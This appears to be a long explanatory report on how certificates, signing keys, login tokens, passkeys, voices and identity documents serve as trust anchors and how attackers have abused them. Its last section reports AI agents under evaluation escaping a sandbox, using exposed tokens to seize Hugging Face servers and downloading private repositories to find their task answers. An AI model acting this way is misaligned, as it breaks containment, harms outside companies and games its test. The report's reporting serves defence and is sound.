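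DigiCert revoked 60 certificates by 17 April. It tied 27 of them to the intruder and revoked the other 33 as a precaution, because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that outsiders found 11 of the 27 on malware and reported them to DigiCert. DigiCert's own investigation found the other 16. Heise online's *After malware attack* counts affected organisations in thirteen countries, including Lenovo and the German security firm DigiFors.

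Outsiders also deserve much of the credit for the discovery of the second machine. They began reporting misused certificates on 5 April, but DigiCert at first handled the reports as routine abuse and did not reopen its investigation until 14 April. *Introducing CylindricalCanine* (Walton, 2026) explains that the certificates stood out to the security company Expel because a Chinese criminal group whose certificates it had tracked since 2024 had suddenly begun using ones from DigiCert, and because some were in the names of companies that had held a DigiCert certificate before. DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher had pursued the matter with its support team.

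The company says it revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it and backdated the revocation to the day the certificate was issued. This avoided the dating mistake that is common elsewhere and invalidated everything signed with those certificates, whether or not it was time-stamped.

The incident may also have caused an error in Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. On 30 April Defender began to mistake two of DigiCert's root certificates for malware and deleted them from some Windows computers, which could then no longer connect securely to websites that used DigiCert certificates. Microsoft corrected the error with an update. SANS cites a statement by Microsoft that the error was related to the break-in, but heise online doubts this because the faulty update came almost two weeks after the last revocation. Whatever the cause, an antivirus program that can edit the root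 store is itself a trust anchor, and its mistakes can affect far more people than 27 false certificates.

### Why keys held in hardware did not help

Since June 2023, CAs and software makers have required publishers to generate and keep their code-signing keys in certified hardware, as Encryption Consulting notes. The rule is a sensible response to thefts like those at Realtek and JMicron. A thief who breaks into a publisher's network can no longer copy the key file, but an intruder who stays in the network may still be able to use the key, as the intruder at DigiNotar did.

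DigiCert's intruder didn't need any customer's existing key. The initialization code lets a customer activate a hardware token, a small device that holds the key. Like a bearer token, the code worked for whoever had it. Someone other than the customer could therefore hold the new key in a device that met every requirement. Hardware can keep a key from being extracted, but it can't verify that the person who set it up was the customer. The conditions that failed were correct identification of the applicant and protection of staff from deception.

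DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff who view customer accounts. It has also limited the file types customers can send, extended multi-factor login and improved its logs. According to CyberInsider, DigiCert also plans to grant special access only when staff need it and to look for unusual patterns in the certificates it issues.

Hiding the codes is probably the most valuable of these changes, because being able to view an account is no longer enough to obtain a certificate. Stronger login would have helped less. NewMaxx points out that DigiCert's analysts already used a login method tied to their own computers, but this didn't stop the intruder, who was working on one of those computers in a session that was already open. Requiring a second employee to approve each delivery would help more against this kind of intruder, but it would also slow down every genuine order.

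### A 460-day limit on certificates

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting on 1 March 2026. Seven CAs and Microsoft, the only software maker to vote, supported it, and two CAs abstained. DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025) explains that the company stays one day under the limit to avoid accidentally exceeding it.

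Under the same assumptions as for website certificates, the change cuts the average time a thief has left to sign new malware from about 590 days to 230. Certificates issued before the change keep their old expiry dates, so a 39-month certificate issued in late February 2026 can be used until May 2029.

The limit does little about people who obtain certificates under false names, because most of them already choose short ones. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the certificates abusers obtained directly from CAs were valid for about a year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software. A one-year certificate costs less, and the buyer expects to lose it once someone detects the malware. Even a certificate within the new limit can serve more than one gang. *Reading the certificate leaves* (Walton, 2026) describes one, issued on 11 April 2024, that a gang was using within about two weeks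 and that a second gang used to sign malware almost a year later, two days before it expired.

Expiry also doesn't cancel a time-stamped signature, so a shorter certificate lifetime limits how much new malware a thief can sign, but signatures on existing malware stay valid. A shorter lifetime would have made no difference in the SolarWinds attack, because the company signed the compromised software with its own certificate. It helps against forgery only indirectly, by moving publishers to new algorithms sooner.

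### Checking how a program was built

The SolarWinds case shows why users need evidence of what happened to software before it was signed. Reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same program down to the last bit, can provide some of that evidence. Ordinary builds vary because they pick up incidental details such as the time and folder names. Once developers have removed these differences, several people can build the program on separate machines and compare the hashes. If an intruder has altered the program on one build server, its hash won't match the others.

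Comparing independent builds would very likely have exposed the altered Orion updates, but only SolarWinds could have done this, since it didn't publish its source code. After the attack, it began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. Open-source projects can let anyone make this comparison. Reproducible builds don't detect malicious code that is already in the source, however, because every machine will build the same malicious program. They also don't protect against a stolen key if the thief signs something entirely new, as Stuxnet's makers did.

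A signed build record is easier for users to check, because they don't have to build anything. It states which source code and which build service produced a file with a particular hash. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a widely used standard for these records, and it has three levels for builds:

1. At level 1, a record exists, but nothing prevents someone from falsifying it.
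2. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply make one up on a laptop.
3. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the instructions that a project runs during its build.

A user who knows which source and build service to expect can reject a file whose record is wrong or missing, even if its signature is valid. This catches a program that a thief built elsewhere and signed with a stolen key, provided the user's software requires a record. It also catches changes made after the build service has finished. But an intruder who controls the build service, as SolarWinds' intruders controlled the company's build server, can make it sign a false record. The higher levels make this harder but don't rule it out, which is a good reason to combine them with reproducible builds.

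Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, makes stolen keys almost useless. The developer logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a ten-minute certificate for a new key. The developer signs the program and throws the key away. A transparency log records the signature, so users can confirm that it was made in those ten minutes, and developers can search for signatures in their names that they didn't make.

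A Sigstore signing key is normally discarded after use, so Stuxnet's makers could not have stolen one from a company's files months later. They would have had to take over a developer's login instead. The weak points would then be the identity provider and the people who can reset accounts there. A program altered before signing would still get a genuine Sigstore signature.

Zhao and colleagues recommend similar public logs for commercial code-signing certificates, which are much harder to study than website certificates because no comparable public record exists. A log might have been of limited help in the DigiCert case. The customers were expecting the certificates they had ordered, so a new entry in their name would not have looked suspicious until they tried to collect the certificate and failed.

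### Stolen credentials at package registries

Most programs include components written by other people, which developers download from package registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. On these registries, an access token often takes the place of a signing key, so a thief or an AI agent with the owner's token can publish a new version of a package under the owner's name.

On 29 April 2026 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud began to spread this way, starting with four packages from the software company SAP that together had more than half a million downloads a week. By the next day it had reached PyTorch Lightning, a popular tool for training AI models. SANS reports that the worm collected credentials from developers and automated build systems and could use stolen tokens to spread further. Researchers found stolen credentials in more than 1,800 code repositories. The owners had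 to replace their cloud passwords and other secrets as well as their registry tokens, because the worm had searched for all of them.

Both registries now offer "trusted publishing", which removes the need for a long-lived token. The owner tells the registry in advance which project and automated procedure may publish the package. When that procedure runs, the build service sends the registry a signed statement of what it is running, and the registry returns a short-lived token, which on PyPI expires after 15 minutes. A worm that searches a developer's laptop then finds no publishing token to steal. This protection depends on the owner deleting old tokens, which otherwise still work.

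Trusted publishing protects against stolen credentials but not against changes made to software before it is published. If an intruder changes the source code or the approved procedure, the registry will issue a token for the malicious version just as it would for a genuine one. Requiring a second person to approve each release reduces this risk if that person looks at what has changed.

None of these measures would have stopped Flame. Build records and logs identify a program by its hash, and the registry relies on a signature to recognise the build service, so a weakness in the hash or signature algorithm would affect them too. The way to prevent such forgeries is to stop accepting a weak algorithm before someone exploits it. This is harder for software than for websites, which will soon have to replace their certificates every few weeks. People expect a program they installed ten years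 ago to keep working, so when its signature algorithm becomes unsafe, either the publisher has to sign it again or users have to do without the check.

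## How have logins and access tokens been forged or stolen?

Tokens like those that let a thief publish someone else's package also control access to e-mail, cloud storage and most office software. Some attackers have copied tokens that an identity provider issued to real users. Others have forged their own, which requires either the provider's signing key or a service that checks tokens badly.

### Why the signing key is a trust anchor

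The payroll company from the login example usually checks the signature on a token without contacting the identity provider. This is quick and lets thousands of services share one provider, but the company can't tell the provider's tokens from ones that a thief has signed with the provider's key. The thief needs no password and can put any name in a token, including an administrator's. The key is therefore a trust anchor for every service that accepts the provider's tokens.

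A copied token gives an attacker much less power than a stolen signing key. It is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it, but only as one user, on the services that accept it, until it expires. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote NIST's guidelines on tokens, explains in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that attacks with a stolen signing key are also far harder to detect, because the forged tokens look legitimate.

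### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Several investigators have linked the group to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents.

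The group forged its tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021, but that still worked in 2023. Microsoft's staff replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, and not often. They stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to this manual process, and Microsoft had no alarm to warn them about old keys that were still active.

The consumer key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. However, Microsoft had started to publish its consumer and business keys in one shared list, and had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell them apart. The mail service therefore accepted the consumer key for business accounts too. Because the key was no longer secret and the checking software was faulty, the group could have opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

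In practice, the attack was selective. Microsoft counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion, on 15 June, and it told Microsoft the next day. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been breached, more than two weeks after the intrusion began. Some of the people Microsoft warned thought the warning was spam or a trick.

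Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or infected computers, and established only on 26 June that the tokens were forged. Withdrawing the key seems to have ended the group's access, since the group almost immediately turned to phishing, or tricking people into giving up their logins. The group also kept trying the withdrawn key. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so these attempts helped investigators work out which accounts the group had been after.

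Nobody has established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, and told the Board in November, but did not correct the public statement until March 2024. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, still describes the key as "exposed by mistake", which is close to Microsoft's leading hypothesis but is not established by the evidence. Because the cause was unknown, Microsoft could not show, when the Board finished its review, that it had closed the way in or that the group had taken no other keys.

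### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

The intruders who altered SolarWinds' Orion updates in 2020 also forged logins. Mascellino reports that they took control of Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that lets an organisation run its own identity provider. They could then forge assertions, the signed statements that other services accept as proof of a login.

The forgeries bypassed multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a phone, besides the password. The identity provider is responsible for checking that second factor, and the services took a valid assertion as evidence that it had. Making everyone change their passwords, the usual response to a break-in, would not have stopped the forgeries from working. A victim had to regain control of its identity provider and replace the signing key.

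Mascellino says thousands of organisations were affected in this way. That is hard to reconcile with the nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies whose networks the intruders are known to have entered after the Orion update, and it may reflect the much larger number that received the update. An organisation that runs its own identity provider has its own signing key, so a thief who steals that key can enter only the services that trust that organisation, whereas Microsoft's consumer key had no such limit.

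### The 2025 flaw in Microsoft Entra

Entra ID is the identity provider behind Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. Each customer organisation has a separate part of it, called a tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that a token from one tenant could give access to another.

According to Mollema's *One Token to rule them all*, an attacker could have acted as an administrator in any Entra tenant, probably except those in separate national clouds, without stealing a signing key. Mollema blames the undocumented internal tokens that Microsoft's services used to act on behalf of users, and an older interface to Entra that did not properly check which tenant such a token came from.

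Customers could not have protected themselves, because the internal tokens bypassed their access rules. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them sooner. Reading a customer's user list and settings left no trace in that customer's logs, although changing something usually did.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it three days later. Microsoft restricted the internal tokens further in August, and Mollema published the findings on 17 September. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its own records. This is good evidence that nobody used the flaw to take over tenants on a large scale, but weaker evidence that nobody quietly read the directories. Microsoft told customers in its public notice that they did not need to act, which was true, but SecurityWeek argues that this disguised how much harm a hostile state could have done.

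### How passkeys and security keys work

Most attackers, lacking a signing key or a flaw like this one, build a fake login page, lure someone to it and pass whatever the person types on to the real site. A code from a phone gives little protection, because the attacker can pass that on within seconds too.

Security keys and passkeys replace the typed secret with a digital signature. A security key is a small device that the user plugs into a computer or holds against a phone. A passkey is usually stored on the phone or laptop, and many services copy it to the owner's other devices.

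1. When the employee registers with the payroll site, the device makes a new key pair for that site. It stores the private key together with the site's address and sends the site the public key.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random value.
3. The browser passes this value to the device, along with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. The device looks for a key that belongs to that address. If it has one, it asks the employee to approve the login, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN.
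5. The device signs the random value and the address together.
6. The site checks the signature with the public key, and also checks that the random value and the address are the right ones.

Suppose the real site is at payroll.example and an attacker has put a perfect copy at payro1l.example. The employee may well miss the difference, but the browser reports the false address, and the device has no key for it. The employee also has no code to type that the attacker could pass on. Even a signature for the false address would be useless, because the real site checks the address in the signed data and would reject it. The random value prevents anyone from reusing an old signature, and a thief who copies the site's user database gets only public keys.

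This protection depends on the browser connecting to the right site, which it checks using certificates. Suppose an attacker could divert the employee's traffic and had a false certificate for payroll.example, like the one DigiNotar's intruder obtained for Google's sites. The attacker could then relay traffic between the employee and the real site under the correct address. The passkey would work as usual, and the attacker could copy the token the site sends back. Such attacks are much harder than putting up a false page.

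NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels of login security. At level 2, users need two proofs of identity, and the service must offer at least one option that resists phishing. NIST tells federal agencies to require their staff, contractors and partners to use such an option. At level 3, every login must resist phishing and the private key must never leave its hardware. Passkeys that synchronise between devices do not qualify for level 3 because their keys have to be copied. A synchronised passkey is probably still the better choice for most people, because someone who loses a phone can log in from another device without going through account recovery.

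### What a secure login leaves open

A passkey protects only the login. Afterwards, the site usually gives the browser a bearer token, which malware on the computer can copy.

In 2021, Storm-0558 stole a token and used it to enter Microsoft's network as an engineer from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought. Microsoft had given the engineer a corporate login without noticing that the group already controlled the engineer's computer. Microsoft believes this intrusion was connected to the forged tokens of 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board saw no direct evidence of a link.

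Attackers can also bypass a passkey through account recovery, by deceiving the help desk or getting into the recovery e-mail account. If a site offers passkeys but still accepts passwords, they can use a fake login page to steal the password instead.

Machine accounts are harder to protect because nobody is there to touch a security key when, for example, a backup program runs overnight. These programs typically log in with a long-lived password or token stored in a file. In the breach at Salesloft, a sales-software company, attackers used stolen tokens of this kind to move through connected systems, according to NHIMG, a group that specialises in machine identities. AI agents often work through the same kind of account.

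### Secrets in public code

Developers sometimes accidentally publish source code that contains passwords and tokens for machine accounts. The security company GitGuardian looks for these secrets in commits (saved batches of code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

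The number of public commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6% (1.34 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.94), and by this measure developers did not become more careless. But an attacker needs only one working secret, so the total matters more than the rate. GitGuardian also calculates that since 2021, leaked secrets have grown about 1.6 times as fast as the number of active developers.

Commits written with the help of AI leaked secrets at twice the usual rate. AI may not explain all of the difference, since people who use it may also write more code that needs secrets to connect to outside services.

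Deleting a leaked secret from the code does not make it safe, because GitHub keeps earlier versions and someone may already have copied it. The owner has to cancel it, and many never do. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. At that pace, the number still working would take more than seven years to halve. The company's headline claim that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid is slightly overstated, because it retested only those that worked when first checked. GitGuardian also sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but the share still working after more than three years is alarming even with these caveats.

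Owners probably hesitate because cancelling a secret breaks every program that uses it, and often nobody has a list of those programs. Customers of certificate authorities hesitate for the same reason.

### Replacing keys and limiting tokens

If these secrets had expired automatically, most of those from 2022 would have been useless long ago. NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommend short lifetimes in their voluntary guidelines on protecting tokens, published in final form on 15 September 2026. As Mascellino summarises them, tokens should last no more than an hour. Providers should replace signing keys at least every 90 days for systems where a breach would do the most harm, and within a year for all others. For all but the least sensitive systems, they should also keep the keys in secure hardware or isolated storage, away from the servers that use them.

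Under the same assumptions as for certificates, a stolen signing key has an average of 45 days left with the 90-day limit and about six months with the one-year limit. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested monthly replacement, which would leave about 15 days. That is still enough time to read a minister's email, so frequent replacement helps mainly against a thief who waits, as Storm-0558 may have done. If it took the 2016 key during the 2021 intrusion, any of these limits would have made the key useless well before May 2023, provided that services also stopped accepting it.

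A one-hour limit on tokens helps when someone has copied a single token, but not when they have stolen a signing key, because they can sign a new token every hour. Software normally renews the token in the background so that users don't have to log in every hour, but an intruder who is still on the computer can often benefit from the renewal too. NIST therefore also limits the whole session. At level 2, users should have to log in again after 24 hours at most, or after an hour without activity. At level 3, they must log in again after 12 hours at most, and should have to after 15 minutes without activity.

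Binding a token to a device makes a stolen copy useless even before the token expires. The device creates a key pair, and the identity provider includes a fingerprint of the public key in the token before signing it. With every request, the device signs a short message with its private key, and the service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token. A thief who has only the token can't produce this signature. The Board recommended a standard for this called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, or DPoP. An intruder who controls the device can still make it sign, as DigiNotar's intruder did with the company's hardware modules. Someone who has the provider's signing key can also get around the binding by forging a token that names their own device key.

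To detect forged tokens, Google, for example, records many of the tokens it issues in a database and looks them up when someone presents them. A forged token isn't in the database, so Google can refuse it even if its signature is valid. According to the Board, this doesn't work when an outside service relies on a cloud company's identity provider, as the payroll site does. Providers can instead limit the damage by using a separate key for each customer, so that a stolen key opens only one organisation's accounts.

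Amazon's cloud service does not use bearer tokens in its main system for signing requests. Each customer's users have their own keys, and each request carries a signature that authorises only that action, so a thief who copies a request can at most repeat it.

The Board found that at least one major provider already used each of the measures it recommended, and concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Customers could have done little to prevent it. They can require passkeys and review who has access, but Pogorelec (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that protecting the signing keys is the cloud provider's responsibility. The State Department discovered the forged tokens with the help of its premium logs, but had no way to make Microsoft's mail service reject them.

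## Can a voice, a face or a document still prove who someone is?

An employee who loses the phone that holds their passkey has to convince the help desk of their identity instead. Help-desk staff, managers who approve payments and bank clerks who compare customers with their passports are all trust anchors, as DigiCert's support analysts were. They judge who someone is by a voice, a face, a document or personal details, and AI can now imitate voices and faces cheaply. However, the help-desk deceptions at MGM Resorts and two British retailers seem to have worked without AI.

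### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in London, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but sent the money after a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was an imitation. The scammers had worked from video and audio of the real people on YouTube, according to police quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, the South China Morning Post reports, and Arup lost HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

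Arup said the scammers had not broken into any of its systems. Instead, the procedure for confirming a payment order failed. The employee had reason to doubt the message, but the call that seemed to confirm it came from the same scammers. Out-of-band verification, which means confirming a message over a second, independent channel, would have required contacting London some other way. Dezeen reports that the employee did roughly that and discovered the fraud, but only after the money had gone. If Arup required other approvals, they did not stop any of the 15 payments.

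### Help desks that reset the wrong account

In September 2023, a ransomware attack on MGM Resorts, which runs casinos and hotels in Las Vegas, shut down slot machines and websites. Palmeri (2023), in *MGM Resort's devastating computer hacking*, puts the lost profits at $100 million. In the best-known account, the attackers found an employee on LinkedIn, phoned the help desk and needed only a ten-minute conversation. The Stack's *MGM Resorts' ransomware attack started with a single phone call* traces this story to vx-underground, a malware-collecting website with criminal contacts. BTW Media notes that MGM's public filings do not confirm it. If the story is true, the help desk failed to verify the caller's identity, and the attackers did not claim to have used AI.

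The evidence is better for the British retailers. Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op were attacked in April 2025, and their executives testified to a parliamentary committee that July. Archie Norman, the chairman of M&S, spoke of "sophisticated impersonation" in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers had posed as a particular person, whose details they had, and got in partly through another company. King's College London describes that company as a contractor whose support desk was apparently tricked into resetting an administrator's password. M&S estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance.

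Rob Elsey, who runs the Co-op's technology, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers had impersonated an employee and answered several security questions correctly to get that person's account reset. They began to misuse the account about an hour later. The Co-op noticed within minutes and prevented the ransomware from running, but it had to rebuild about 40 important machines and took roughly two weeks to restore service. Neither Norman nor Elsey mentioned AI when explaining how the attackers got in.

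Investigators have linked both attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose group of English-speaking criminals. Krebs (2025) writes in *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* that the group's members often pose as employees or contractors to deceive help desks. Two young men from the group attacked Transport for London (TfL) in 2024. They obtained partial login details from criminal marketplaces, then asked for the second login factor to be reset. A senior officer told Infosecurity Magazine that this took them several attempts. Multi-factor login offered little protection because they persuaded TfL to replace the second factor. A help desk that judges each request separately also gives a persistent caller many chances.

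The police say the attack cost TfL £29 million, and TfL says it lost another £10 million in income. In July 2026 a judge sentenced both men to five and a half years in prison. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair Sentencing Remarks* (2026) mention "social engineering" (deceiving people) and sophisticated software, but not AI.

### How well people recognise cloned voices

These criminals did well without AI, but a cloned voice can also deceive someone who knows how the real person sounds. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Gartner survey in which 41% of security chiefs reported cloned-voice calls in the past year and 36% reported fake video calls. The survey counts companies that noticed at least one attempt, so it doesn't show how often the calls succeed.

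*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the problem of recognising a colleague on the phone. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who had to say whether both came from the same person. Nobody told the listeners that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two real people with similar voices. The listeners were comparing strangers, however, and might have done better with a close colleague.

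Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%.

The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments of whether a recording was real or fake from 1,768 people who played an online game. The fakes came from 138 systems, and players recognised 71.2% of them, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar study in 2021. But they accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. People had become more suspicious without getting better at telling the difference. Players did worst on fakes from commercial services, which are among the easiest to obtain, and recognised 61.3% of those.

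The players had volunteered, knew that they were listening for fakes and could replay each clip. Help-desk staff have none of these advantages, so they would probably miss more. But the game showed difficult fakes more often than easy ones, which is a reason to expect staff to miss fewer. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.

In a much smaller experiment, reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 clips of the opening lines of scam calls to 22 people. The listeners correctly identified whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, and often felt confident when they were wrong. They took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, but the AI voices had those too. With so few listeners and only two human and two artificial speakers, the experiment is weak evidence that people do worse than chance, but it does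 show that familiar clues can mislead.

Training people to spot fake voices doesn't look like a solution. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, players' accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15 rounds, then levelled off, and some of the rise may have come from weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not improve their answers.

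### What automatic detectors add

Müller and Choong ran their own detector on the same clips, and it was right 94.5% of the time. But it caught only 83.7% of fakes from systems built like large language models, the type that dominates open-source speech generation. Detectors in general also do poorly on fakes from systems they were not trained on, and an attacker can choose a new system.

Even the average error rate would produce mostly false alarms at a help desk, because almost all callers are genuine. Suppose a company receives 10,000 genuine calls and 10 that use cloned voices, and the detector is wrong about 5.5% of each. It will catch nine or ten of the cloned voices, but it will also flag 550 genuine calls. About 98% of its alarms will be false, and staff who learn this may start to ignore them.

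Müller and Choong suggest having people review the clips the detector is unsure about. This may not help much. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an earlier study, also led by Müller, in which people and detectors tended to fail on the same kinds of fake.

*Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that only 10% of security teams have defences built for deepfakes. The figure comes from Pindrop, which sells such defences.

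### Should a familiar voice count as evidence?

One response to cloned voices and faces is to keep identifying people by how they look and sound, but add better checks. These include detectors and liveness checks, which try to establish that a real person is in front of the camera, for example by asking them to turn their head. This approach is convenient because it can run on every call, requires no preparation, and still works for someone who has lost every device.

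The main weakness of detection is that it estimates whether a voice is artificial, when the help desk needs to know whether the caller is the employee. A criminal who phones in their own voice would pass both a perfect detector and a liveness check. Arup is the only case above where such tools would clearly have had something to detect. A help desk could also compare the caller's voice or face with a stored sample. That would stop an ordinary impostor, but a good clone is made to match the sample, so the decision would again depend on the detector.

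The opposite view is that appearance should no longer count at all. *Deepfake Voice Calls* (Sreedharan, 2026) advises companies to "verify the channel, not the voice". Staff who receive a request for money or a password reset should hang up and call back on a number already in the company's directory. Large payments should also require a code phrase agreed in advance, and two people should approve any transfer or sensitive reset. Sreedharan runs a security company, but these rules cost little and don't require buying a product. A stricter version accepts only a signature from a registered key or a visit in person.

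In the two larger listening studies, even people who were listening for fakes missed 29% to 39% of them and rejected about a third of the real voices, so the sound of a voice is a poor basis for a reset. Some alternatives work better than others. Calling the real finance chief would very probably have saved Arup's money, but the Co-op's security questions, which were also arranged in advance, failed because someone else knew the answers. The intruders then copied Co-op members' names, addresses and dates of birth, which other companies often ask for. A random code phrase is harder to find out, although an employee can still be tricked into revealing it.

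Calling back doesn't work if the employee has lost the phone, and it relies on the phone company, whose staff can also be tricked. Krebs reports that between July and December 2022, three criminal groups got into T-Mobile's network over 100 times by tricking its employees out of their logins. They sold a service that moved any T-Mobile number to a new device, so a call to the number on file could have reached the thief. Requiring two approvals helps only if the second person checks separately. Arup's employee saw several apparent colleagues on one call, and a second approver on that call might have been just as convinced.

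Employers can avoid many of these decisions by registering two security keys for each employee, so that someone who loses one can log in with the other. If both are gone, an in-person visit is the strongest check left. TfL chose this after its attack, and the National Crime Agency says all 28,000 employees had to go to an office for a password reset. Similarly, early in M&S's recovery, everyone working on its systems had to be inside a data centre. Requiring everyone to come in is a heavy burden in an emergency, but the burden is much lighter if the rule covers only the few people who have lost both keys, or only administrators.

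The evidence favours the second view wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. Detectors are still useful as alarms. If a company responds to a suspicious call only by calling back, the 550 false alarms take some time but lock nobody out. Detectors become dangerous when a company treats the absence of an alarm as proof of identity.

### Identity documents sent over the internet

A bank that opens an account online for a new customer, or a company that hires someone it has never met, has no prior arrangement to rely on, such as a registered key or a known phone number. It typically asks for a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Software looks for signs of tampering, compares the two faces and runs a liveness check.

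A photo of a document has much the same weakness as a bearer token, since anyone with a copy can send it. Checking a face adds less protection than it used to. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* bases its finding on pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT. ChatGPT may do less well with ordinary people, whose pictures were probably rarer in its training data. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 people with exceptional face-recognition skills spotted synthetic faces better than 381 people with ordinary skills, but a bank can't expect most of its clerks to be that skilled. Software is not a safe substitute either, since *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* describes current detection tools as not accurate enough.

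These experiments used faces without documents or liveness checks. They show that a convincing portrait is weak evidence of identity, but don't give an error rate for the whole procedure. A liveness check depends on the video coming from the applicant's camera, which is hard to establish when the applicant owns the phone.

Many passports contain a chip with the holder's details and portrait, signed by the country that issued the passport. A phone can read the chip and check the signature, which an image generator can't produce. This check shows that the data is genuine, but it doesn't show that the applicant is the person in the portrait, and a thief with a stolen passport can try to match the portrait with a synthetic face. NIST's identity guidelines allow remote checks at the lower two of their three levels of identity proofing, but require the applicant to appear in person at the highest.

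## What have AI agents done with credentials and signing keys so far?

Most computer systems require only a password, a token or a signature, so an AI agent seldom has to imitate a voice or a face. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute each found that agents they were testing had acted against outside people or companies. The agents were trying to complete security exercises, and nobody had told them to attack outsiders. The testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. These incidents are good evidence of what agents can do with credentials, but they don't show how often criminals use agents this way.

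### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they then looked for the answers to their tasks on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

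Before the agents arrived, some Hugging Face users had left access tokens exposed on the internet, and one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset. Anyone who held a token could publish on the platform under its owner's name. The agents used exposed tokens like these and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on 41 of the company's data-processing workers. From there they collected credentials for its cloud accounts, code repositories, messaging system and private network. They got from a single worker to administrator access on several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

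The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI says the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, which included a weekend.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. One agent used a recovered key to propose a change to a private repository, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. This is the most important finding for people outside the company, because an altered package could have spread to the many people who download from Hugging Face, as the Orion updates did. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and advised its users to replace their own tokens.

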